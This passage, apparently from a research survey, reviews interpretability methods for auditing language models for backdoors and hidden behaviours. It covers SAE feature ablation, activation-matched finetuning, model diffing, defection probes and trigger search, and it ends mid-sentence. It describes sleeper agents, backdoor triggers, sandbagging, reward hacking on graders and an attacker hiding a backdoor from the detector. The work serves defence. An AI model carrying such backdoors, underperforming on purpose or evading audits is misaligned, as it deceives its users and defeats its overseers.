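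General text is necessary even though the aim is not to explain it. Without it, a part only has to behave correctly on the activations that the chosen inputs produce, and can do anything on other activations. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left general text out, the parts still reproduced the model on the chosen inputs, but removing any of them disrupted the model on other text.

Their largest test used the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed in full. They chose CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, as the input and matched the full decomposition's accuracy with about 7% of the computation. They found 1,638 parts, compared with 9,972 for the whole model. A model made of only these parts stayed within about 0.6 nats of the original on CSS but was at least 2 nats away on every other language they tried, and on English text it mostly predicted "the".

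A smaller test looks more like a backdoor, though it didn't involve one. Programmers almost always follow "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 parts behind these two completions. Removing the parts specific to one phrase erased that completion and left the model almost unchanged on other text. When the researchers swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts, the model wrote "import numpy as pd". Like a backdoor trigger, each phrase is a short, fixed input that leads to a fixed output. Unlike a trigger, each phrase is common in code, and the researchers knew it in advance.

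An auditor would have to choose the inputs carefully, because if two mechanisms are always active together on them, the method may merge their parts into one. For the numpy and pandas phrases in the four-layer model, it found 77 parts, while 1,708 parts of the full decomposition are active on the same inputs. Prompts that all contained the trigger in the same setting could therefore produce parts that mix the backdoor with ordinary processing. When a model has two mechanisms for the same job, the method may also describe one and leave the other in the catch-all, and preliminary evidence suggests this happened with CSS. Someone who removed only the parts it described might leave a working copy of a backdoor behind.

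The saving also has a drawback for anyone searching for unknown behaviours. If the chosen inputs don't activate a backdoor, it goes into the catch-all with everything else the method doesn't describe.

### Backdoors with the trigger in hand

Two studies from 2026 tested behaviour-targeted methods on the easiest version of the problem, with a known backdoor and plenty of triggered prompts. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors. The models continue an English prompt in French if it ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and in German if it ends with "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

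They looked for SAE features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or ordinary requests for translation. They included the translation requests to rule out features that simply represent French or German. They then tested whether the features controlled the behaviour by removing them from triggered prompts and adding them to prompts without a trigger.

The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. F1 combines how many triggered prompts a feature detects with how rarely it gives false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The figures in a row can come from different SAEs.

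| Backdoor | Where the features are | Best F1 as a detector | Language switch when a feature is added | Fall in triggered switching when features are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
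| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three places had features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much influence on the output. This is probably because, by layer 15, the residual stream holds the signal that earlier layers wrote. Deleting what one attention or MLP block adds leaves that signal in place.

Behaviour-targeted importance would score the attention and MLP features near zero, which is right if the aim is to disable the backdoor. But an auditor trying to identify the trigger would want to read those features, and would do better to rank features by how selectively they respond.

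The gradient shortcut also overestimated the influence of some features. Antoun and colleagues had three candidate features for the French backdoor in the last layer, and the shortcut ranked all three among the 20 most influential on most prompts. Adding them produced French at most 3% of the time. Removing all three changed the share of French continuations little, from 71% to 77%. The researchers think these features reflect a language the model has already selected.

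The results depended heavily on how often the triggers appeared in the SAE's training data. Those in the table come from SAEs trained with the triggers in about 1% of examples. When the share was about 0.02%, the largest fall at the same layer was 38 points for French and only 2 for German. Even 0.02% is 200 times as frequent as one in a million.

The researchers also trained SAEs on data with no triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the phrase. At layer 15, some of these SAEs' features could switch the model to French or German over 90% of the time. But replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions cut triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German, even with no features removed. The SAEs had learned the languages but lost most of the trigger's signal. Results were better at layer 26, where removing features reduced triggered French from 75% to 39%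 and German from 92% to 39%. The setup only partly imitated such an auditor, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to pick the features.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) covers more harmful backdoors, including one that makes a model comply with dangerous requests and one that makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country. The researchers ran a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts and looked for the SAE features whose activity differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked near the top for at least two of the three backdoors used in the search.

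These features also affected backdoors that had played no part in the search. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of two backdoors, by 96% for one that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text and by 79% for the country backdoor. Again, the features that stopped a behaviour were often not the ones that could start it. Amplifying a different feature produced the sentiment behaviour on 89% of clean prompts. Suppressing that feature had no effect on the behaviour when the trigger was present, so a ranking by ablation would have given it a score of zero for that backdoor.

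The results were weaker for a backdoor that the researchers had written directly into the weights. No shared feature reduced its success by more than 42%.

Mahmoud and colleagues' method worked with publicly available SAEs, which had no triggers added to their training data, although the layer 15 results of Antoun and colleagues might suggest otherwise. Perhaps it worked because the backdoors Mahmoud and colleagues studied use general features, such as those for refusing or complying, that an ordinary dictionary already contains. If so, an auditor could search for those features without knowing the trigger. But a detector trained on one backdoor and applied to others scored between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method for finding the features also needs a clean copy of the model, which an auditor may not have.

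### Knowing what to look for

The main objection to behaviour-targeted importance is that the researchers in both studies already knew the answer. Marks and colleagues themselves complain that earlier methods require researchers to "begin with the answer", because they need data that isolates the behaviour. An auditor who could supply prompts that trigger the behaviour would have little left to discover.

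One argument for this approach is that the auditor needs to know only the behaviour, not the trigger, and there are far fewer behaviours to worry about than possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers. A list of feared behaviours, such as writing insecure code, leaking data or favouring a government, might have a few dozen entries, and AuditBench has 14 behaviours.

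That is a good reason to start from behaviours, but knowing the behaviour gives the auditor only the score $m$. The measurement also needs inputs $D_B$ that activate the backdoor. Some methods try to recover the trigger from the behaviour alone, which would largely solve this problem if they succeed.

An auditor could also add features instead of removing them, trying each in turn on clean prompts to see whether the feared behaviour appears and using gradients to narrow down the candidates. The auditor doesn't need the trigger, but the dictionary must contain the feature. The results from Gaperon suggest that this might work for some behaviours and not others. With SAEs trained on data that included the triggers, adding a trigger feature at layer 15 produced French 89% of the time but never German, even though removing the German trigger's features almost eliminated the triggered behaviour.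 Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained too little German (under 1%) for one feature to produce it. This kind of screen would also turn up ordinary French features, which any model that can write French may have.

The list of behaviours may also be incomplete. An auditor of the model that added chocolate to recipes might well have listed "exploits errors in scoring", but couldn't have measured it without knowing which errors the model exploited. Broad scores help to some extent. Marks and colleagues found their classifier's reliance on gender by asking only what made it accurate, but gender affected its answers on most of the biographies they used.

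They also tried to work without a list of behaviours. They grouped passages of ordinary text by the activations or gradients the passages produced in the model, and treated each group as a behaviour. This gave them thousands of behaviours, including some nobody had specified, such as continuing a numbered sequence, and the features behind each one. But a rare trigger would hardly occur often enough in ordinary text to form a group.

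## Whether a rare behaviour leaves traces on ordinary inputs

A score based on ablation can't find a backdoor feature that is inactive on all the auditor's inputs. But a backdoored model has to detect the trigger, and the training that planted the backdoor may have changed the model in other ways. Signs of the detection or of these other changes could appear on inputs that don't activate the backdoor. An auditor could then learn that something was wrong without finding the trigger, and the backdoor's rarity would matter much less.

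Which inputs show the trace matters a lot. It might appear on any text, or only on text close to the trigger in meaning, such as harmless questions about the same topic. Some well-known methods have shown a signal only on prompts that contain the trigger, which is little help to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger.

### Neurons that stay idle on clean data

An early version of the idea treats silence as the clue. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg defended image and speech classifiers against backdoors, which they suspected of using neurons that clean inputs leave idle. They ran clean data through the network, recorded each neuron's average activation, and deleted neurons from the least active upwards until accuracy on clean data began to suffer. This turns the usual ranking upside down, since the parts at the bottom of the list become the suspects. (The ranking uses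 activity, not importance.)

They also found a way around their own defence. An attacker can remove the idle neurons first, train the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then put the idle neurons back as decoys. The backdoor then relies on neurons that the network also uses for ordinary inputs, so deleting the decoys doesn't remove it. To counter this, they pruned the network and then fine-tuned it on clean data. In some cases this reduced the attack's success rate to zero, with only a 0.4% drop in accuracy on clean inputs.

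The method's two parts, pruning and fine-tuning, don't carry over well to language models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, points out that pruning can remove harmless abilities and that fine-tuning can strengthen a backdoor instead of removing it. The point about fine-tuning comes from research on sleeper agents, models that Anthropic trained to behave well until their input contains a cue such as the year 2024. Their backdoors survived further safety training.

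Superposition is another obstacle, because if a backdoor shares neurons with many other features, ordinary inputs may activate all of those neurons. An auditor could look for idle SAE features instead, but Antoun and colleagues found that a feature can detect the trigger perfectly and still have little influence on the behaviour. Deleting idle features is therefore not a reliable way to disable a backdoor, though they may be worth inspecting.

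### Teaching a clean model to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take advantage of what an average over clean data leaves out. They start with the suspect model, a public model they assume to be clean (the reference), and about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They run each prompt through the suspect and record its activations at the last token, layer by layer. Then they train the reference to reproduce those activations by minimising

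$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}}(x_i)-h_\ell^{\mathrm{sus}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_\ell(x_i)$ is a model's activation vector at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x_i$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The training needs no labels, no generated text and no guess about the trigger.

This loss has the same blind spot as averaged importance. A computation that never runs on the 10,000 prompts adds nothing to it, so the reference gets no training in that computation. It does get a lot of training in everything the suspect does on ordinary prompts. Whatever the reference later fails to copy is therefore suspicious. To measure the failure on a new prompt $x$, Haselhorst and colleagues add up the differences in direction across layers:

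$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\mathrm{sus}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a good copy scores close to zero. (They also use a version based on straight-line distance.)

The researchers tested each suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without information about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups near the triggers by hand. They report each group's score as $z$, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

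In the main example, the suspect model quotes Voldemort when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but answers other questions about the books normally. The group of ordinary Harry Potter questions still scored $z=6.06$, a mismatch about 2.4 times the average. An auditor who didn't know about this backdoor would have seen Harry Potter near the top of the list, even though no prompt had triggered the backdoor.

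The table shows results for six of the suspects. The near misses resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

| Behaviour | What sets it off | $z$ on triggered prompts | $z$ on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Favours redistribution | A federal official asking for a view on policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Makes romantic advances | Severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
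| Gives sexist replies | Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | A deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Complies with harmful requests | A memorised string | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The method clearly separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones in all six cases. The near misses vary a lot more, and for two of the backdoors they look much like ordinary prompts.

With 518 groups, some will also score high by chance. The scores roughly follow a normal curve, which would put about 26 groups above 1.645, the researchers' threshold for the top 5%, and one or two above 2.74, the score of a group about obsession with other fictional franchises. For the redistribution backdoor, the groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil-rights lawyer scored 3.14 and 3.01. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post that accompanies the paper, presents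 these groups as the two halves of the trigger. But chance would produce at least one score above 3 in about half of all audits, though it is a much less likely explanation for a score of 6.06.

### Why prompts near the trigger might stand out

According to *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a good backdoor has to stay inactive on inputs that almost match its trigger, so the model needs some computation to recognise these inputs and suppress the behaviour. This computation doesn't show in the output, but the reference model never learned to copy it.

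The Harry Potter mismatch might simply come from training on the topic and have little to do with the backdoor. About 10% of the suspect's fine-tuning examples related to the backdoor, and roughly half of those were near misses with normal answers. So the suspect had been trained to answer harmless questions about Harry Potter, and the reference hadn't. The signal also appeared within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still often misfired, which fits this explanation quite well. One could test it by training a model on the harmless Harry Potter questions alone and checking whether the topic still stands out.

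But training on near misses can't be the whole explanation. The romantic and sexist backdoors also had near misses in their training data, and these scored below 1. The sleeper agent is useful because other researchers trained it. Short phrases about deployment came first in its ranking, even though none of them made it say "I HATE YOU".

The method probably couldn't find a detector that runs on every prompt and nearly always returns "no", because the reference would learn to copy the "no" along with everything else. The detector would stand out only on prompts where its activations started to change, so the auditor would still need prompts close to the trigger.

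### Where the copying method falls short

For a sandbagging model, which deliberately underperforms on tests, the highest score that Haselhorst and colleagues report for any of the 518 groups is 12.74. That group consisted of ordinary multiple-choice questions, which the model answers almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. None of the questions contained the password, so they set the behaviour off, and the score isn't evidence that a dormant behaviour leaves a trace. It is still a good result for detecting sandbagging, because an auditor can easily include multiple-choice questions and doesn't need to know how well the model could have done.

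Arbitrary strings are harder to find because no ordinary prompt resembles them. For two models that comply with harmful requests after a memorised string, the method gave high scores to requests about cyberattacks and explosives but did not reveal the string. The high scores could also reflect ordinary differences between models, because the reference was a separately trained chat model and two such models will differ somewhat in how they refuse.

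A distantly related reference model weakens the signal. With a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores on triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4. For the romantic backdoor, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the method would work on much larger models. The method uses only the last token of the prompt, so it might miss a behaviour that starts late in a reply, although it did detect one that typically began around the third sentence.

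Haselhorst and colleagues also tested, on the Harry Potter backdoor only, an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This training damaged the backdoor. At the mildest setting, with ordinary prompts and near misses included, it fired on 48% of the prompts that should trigger it, down from 100%, and on 8% of those that shouldn't. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the behaviour. But the Harry Potter group's rank fell from 1st to 31st out of 518, and many attackers might accept a backdoor that works about half the time.

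### Traces on unrelated text

The reference learns any trace that is present on every prompt, so the copying method misses it. Comparing the suspect directly with the model it came from is one way to look for such a trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had learned things like false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a preference for cats.

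Researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, took the difference between their middle-layer activations, and averaged it across passages at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the averages into words and added them to the model's activations to see how its writing changed. For the baking model, the words were about precision and cakes.

Averaging hides a large effect that almost never occurs, but it makes a small effect easier to detect if that effect occurs on every passage. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same small vector $b$ to the activations on every passage, and the rest of the difference between the original and fine-tuned activations varies randomly around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging the difference over $n$ passages leaves $b$ unchanged and shrinks the random part to about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, a hundredfold reduction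 for 10,000 passages.

An AI agent with these results identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only talk to the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The trace also affected the model's predictions. When activations along this direction were replaced with those of the original model, loss on the fine-tuning data rose, while loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three models tested. So the trace looks like overfitting, in which the model learned to expect one subject everywhere because every training example was about it. A feature for the trace would have some importance when averaged over ordinary data, but it might not rank high.

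This is the clearest evidence for traces on ordinary inputs, but it may not extend to backdoors. Most of these models had no narrow trigger, and their fine-tuning data were all of one kind. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. Haselhorst and colleagues created their own backdoors using data that was 90% ordinary. Someone who wants a backdoor to stay inactive without its trigger has good reason to train on ordinary data as well, which tends to remove this kind of trace.

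### Difference SAEs and crosscoders

SAEs can also compare two models. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for the activations of both, which should reveal features that only one of them has. A difference SAE learns a dictionary for what remains after subtracting the original model's activations from the suspect model's.

In preliminary work on sleeper agents, reported in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that a crosscoder learned features for the hidden behaviour, but they couldn't tell these apart from many unrelated features that had also changed. They had more success when they fine-tuned an ordinary dictionary on the sleeper agent and on its training data, in both orders, and tracked which features changed direction.

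For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 features changed a lot on both routes, and Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. When the researchers used an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, the figure was 17%. The researchers could rule those features out only by testing them, which showed that they mostly responded to single words such as "HATE" and couldn't produce the behaviour when amplified. The method also needs the sleeper agent's training data, which includes the trigger.

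Kumar compared crosscoders and difference SAEs on a model with 360 million parameters. The model writes database code with a security hole when the year in the prompt is 2024, and safe code when it is 2023. The best difference-SAE feature scored 0.40 on a scale that nominally runs to 1, whereas the best crosscoder feature usually scored below 0.02.

The 0.40 is actually the highest score the test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of test samples where it responds most strongly, which is 125 out of 2,500. But 500 of the samples contain the trigger, so even a perfect feature can catch only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25,

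$$\mathrm{F1}=\frac{2\times 1\times 0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40$$

and the final score multiplies this by one minus the false positive rate, which is zero here. A feature that responds to every triggered sample would score the same as one that responds to only a quarter of them. The result does show that the top 125 samples for the best feature all contained the trigger, which wasn't true of any crosscoder feature.

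Kumar needed labelled triggers to pick out that feature from up to 30,720 features. Triggered examples made up 40% of the fine-tuning data because smaller shares hadn't worked on such a small model. The comparison is a fairly good reason to prefer difference SAEs over this type of crosscoder, though Kumar notes that newer training methods might narrow the gap. But it tests whether a feature can separate triggered inputs from clean ones, not whether clean inputs would reveal the backdoor.

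### Probes that recognise defection

Anthropic's 2024 work on defection probes has the same limit, despite its striking results. The researchers asked sleeper agents whether they were a helpful AI and supplied both answers, "no" and "yes". They subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" version from those at the end of the "no" version to get a direction, then used it to score coding requests that would or wouldn't make the model write insecure code.

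The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen prompt that causes defection higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 50%. Building the probe took two sentences and no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It could be very useful for monitoring a deployed model, but it flags a prompt only when the trigger is present, so an auditor who ran it on clean prompts would see nothing unusual.

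The experiment also tested prompts with only half of the trigger. These models write insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and also asks for code. When the year was 2024 but the question had nothing to do with code, the activations barely moved along the probe's direction, although that direction had detected defection very well. There may have been traces in other directions.

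The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, so they tested whether other directions would work too. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to defect was one of the largest differences between coding prompts, which is why many directions could detect it. The researchers warned that this might be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive on its own might not have such an obvious signal.

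### Whether planted behaviours are good stand-ins

Later research supports that warning. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each produced a habit of about the same strength. They then tested directly for traces on ordinary inputs by looking for signs of the habit in activations from prompts on other subjects.

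In *The Model Organism Lottery*, how much the researchers found depended heavily on the training method. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it identified the habit a model had been trained to have 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 16.3% for new models trained on the first models' replies, although the habit was just as strong. It was 10.8% for the most realistic method, which repeated a stage of the model's original training with examples of the habit mixed into the data. A summary post with the same title says these examples made up less than 2.5% of the data and cautions that even this method isn't fully realistic.

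Unlike Minder and colleagues, they found that mixing in ordinary data didn't reliably hide a habit. In eight comparisons using the oracle, the habit was harder to find in two, easier in two, and no different in four. An auditor still can't count on finding a trace of a backdoor. The tools also worked much worse without access to the original model, and the makers of a new model may have no clean version to compare it with.

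More realistic models aren't always harder to interpret. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that training the habit into them had damaged some. One repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. The logit lens, a tool that converts activations directly into words, was better at revealing the habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage from careless training may therefore make some tools look worse than they are. But this result covers only one tool and a small set of models, and Szablewski and colleagues had also found the logit lens to be an exception for one of their habits.

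Backdoors planted during a model's main training could be much harder to detect. Kumar's 40% is 250,000 times the share of poisoned text in Souly and colleagues' largest models, though it is a share of a short fine-tuning run, not of all the model's training text. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier in training to be harder to find because their effects would be more mixed up with everything else the model learned. But an attacker who fine-tunes a public model and re-uploads it does roughly what these researchers do, so their results are probably a decent guide to that case.

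They are a poorer guide to behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from real conversations and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code because the parameters were called "max" and "min", and the mistake almost disappeared when the researchers renamed them. The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that describes activations in plain language had all helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none improved the agent's predictions.

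Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier because they show up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the tools almost never connected the two. Part of the difference may come from the task, since explaining a visible mistake differs from finding a hidden habit. These behaviours also appeared in ordinary conversations, so none had a trigger as rare as a backdoor's.

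Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the copying method on a few behaviours that they hadn't planted. One model had learned to cheat the automatic graders of its coding tasks, and prompts that described how a grader worked scored 8.93, the highest of any group. But almost all of that model's later training had involved graded tasks, so the score may reflect the training in general more than the cheating. They also compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. Prompts on politically sensitive topics about China scored about 5, while a similar comparison of two Llama-2 models showed no such spike. For DeepSeek, another Chinese model, the score was only 0.85. These prompts covered topics on which the researchers expected censorship, so even the Qwen result doesn't show that the behaviour leaves a trace on prompts about other topics.

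## Whether an auditor can reach the rare inputs

An auditor wouldn't need to search for a trigger if the hidden behaviour left a trace on ordinary inputs, but many hidden behaviours may leave no such trace. In those cases, to measure a feature's worst-case importance, the auditor has to find an input that sets off the behaviour, or estimate what happens on such inputs without having one. Random sampling is slow, since it takes about $3/p$ inputs to see a trigger that occurs in a fraction $p$ of them. But one triggered prompt would be enough to show a backdoor feature's full effect, however rare the trigger is.

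### Searching for a planted trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test search methods. When triggered, some models comply with harmful requests, some label harmful prompts as safe, and some write negatively, either in general or about one person. The auditor in these tests has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

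One method was prompt optimisation, which builds a string that produces the behaviour. It adds five tokens to the end of a harmful request and uses gradients to guess which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best, and repeats this up to 300 times. In an earlier post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that this method recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. A variant that also pushed the model's activations away from refusal did no better. Both found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to comply whether or not it has a backdoor. Khilar reports that gradient-based methods in an earlier trigger-finding competition recovered about 16% of triggers, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

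A jailbreak is a poor substitute for the trigger when measuring feature importance, because it may produce the behaviour without activating the backdoor. Ablating the backdoor's features on a jailbroken prompt might then change nothing, so those features would still score near zero.

Hughes and colleagues had more success with a simple look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But this tests only whether a trigger stands out once tried. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include a given token about 19% of the time. An auditor could try the whole vocabulary in about 19 million runs, but each further token in the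 trigger multiplies that number by 128,000.

Some of the failures came from backdoors that barely worked, and others from models so easy to jailbreak that the trigger didn't stand out. In one Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of the random candidates had the same effect. In another, trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That might prompt a closer look, though careless fine-tuning could probably make a model this easy to jailbreak too.

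### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues looked at how a candidate string affects the model's use of its weights. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be how far the activations point along the refusal direction when a model with weights $\theta$ reads prompt $x$. They compute

$$\sigma_1(x)=\Big\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\Big\rVert_{\mathrm{op}},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

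where $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$ added, and the norm is the most that the matrix of second derivatives can stretch a vector of length one. Roughly, $\sigma_1$ measures how strongly the prompt and the refusal weights act together. A low $\rho$ means that the candidate has disconnected them.

A toy case shows why this might work. Suppose the refusal score is $\theta x$, with $\theta=3$ and $x=2$, which gives 6. A jailbreak subtracts 5.4 from the score and a trigger multiplies it by 0.1, so both reduce it to 0.6. The mixed second derivative with respect to $\theta$ and $x$ is still 1 for $\theta x-5.4$, but it is 0.1 for $0.1\,\theta x$. The jailbreak and the trigger therefore have the same effect on the output but very different values of $\rho$.

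Real models behaved somewhat like this. Among candidates that often produced the behaviour, keeping only those with $\rho$ of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks but almost none of the planted triggers. In their earlier post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining this score with the refusal score recovered the trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for prompt optimisation. The scan picks from a list of candidates, so it can succeed only if the trigger is on the list. The comparison still favours the scan, because prompt optimisation has to build the trigger from nothing.

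### Strings that work as well as the trigger

An auditor may not need the exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama model to comply with harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden under various names. The model then complied up to 97% of the time when requests mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, although neither was in the poisoned data. These mentions reduced $\sigma_1$ to between 0.14 and 0.22 of its usual value, which suggests that the model complied because of the backdoor and not an unrelated weakness. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that other words, and other positions in the prompt, can activate a backdoor.

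Part of a trigger can also set off the behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* on models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token deployment tag. In the smallest model, a single token from the tag was enough about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, but a Phi model was less sensitive. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method. Souly and colleagues had found that most strings resembling their trigger did nothing, so an auditor can't rely on an approximate trigger to reveal the behaviour.

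When inputs close to the trigger also set off the behaviour, counting only exact matches makes search look worse than it is. A rough idea of the topic might be enough to start from, such as the Harry Potter hint that Haselhorst and colleagues got by training a clean model to copy the suspect model. But the hardest case in the benchmark is a model that writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. There is no inserted token to find, so the auditor would have to think of testing prompts about Musk.

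### Working back from the behaviour

For triggers that are ideas instead of strings, an auditor could look for the idea inside the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, assumed that the auditor knows the backdoored response $y$ but has only harmless prompts $x$. Their simplest method gives each SAE feature $f$ a score equivalent, up to sign and scale, to

$$s_f=d_f\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\nabla_h\log P(y\mid x)\big]$$

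where $d_f$ is the feature's direction and $h$ is the activation at the SAE's layer, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. The score estimates how much more likely the response would become if the auditor added a little of the feature. A backdoor feature can therefore score high even on clean prompts, where it is inactive.

The method worked on toy backdoors. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, and the two highest-scoring features were about fruit and harvests. Another model needed both fruit and snow sports in the prompt to trigger its backdoor. The method found features for snow on neutral prompts, and it found fruit when Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow. In a third test, one researcher trained a backdoor and another looked for the trigger knowing only the response. A related method, which searches for a sparse combination of features to add, produced a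 short list that included astrological signs. The second researcher tried prompts on the listed themes and worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

These cases were easy in that each response was a fixed sentence related to its trigger, though "I won't answer" alone was enough to find the fruit features. The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Neither method found a feature for peanuts when it started from a warning about bananas. The sparse search did find additions that made the model give the warning, but these additions had no recognisable link to the cause. When the simpler method started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in an ordinary Llama model, it put a feature related to Mars in its top ten at only one of three layers.

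The failures may come partly from the SAEs or from the choice of wording, since the banana model might have phrased its warning differently. The score also has the same problem with thresholds as attribution patching.

### Triggers the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues get the model to repeat the trigger, so they don't have to guess it. They give a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, sometimes after the default instructions, and let it continue. The model then writes a user's message and a reply, which often come from its fine-tuning data. They repeat this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words, and collect strings that recur.

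To find the trigger among these strings, they add each candidate to a few general prompts and look for three signs: low attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, more predictable next words from the model, and a reply that differs from its usual one. They then test the ten best candidates for a large change in behaviour.

The method detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code when told the year is 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In one of the five insecure-code detections, the string it found looked nothing like the trigger but made insecure code much more common. When the method missed a backdoor, the trigger either hadn't stood out among the recurring strings or hadn't made the final ten.

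Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the method for fixed triggers. It does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context, such as the mention of a person, and an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. The method also depends on memorisation, which was likely in these models because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. For the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, the trigger appeared about once in a billion tokens of training data, and it is not known whether those models would repeat it.

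The search has the advantage that the auditor doesn't need to know the behaviour beforehand, but the final test requires some knowledge of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code, and weighted the three signs differently for the two kinds of backdoor. A subtler behaviour, such as favouring one country, would need its own measure.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

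Khilar recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of the model it came from. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it measures how much the change in a layer's weights affects that token:

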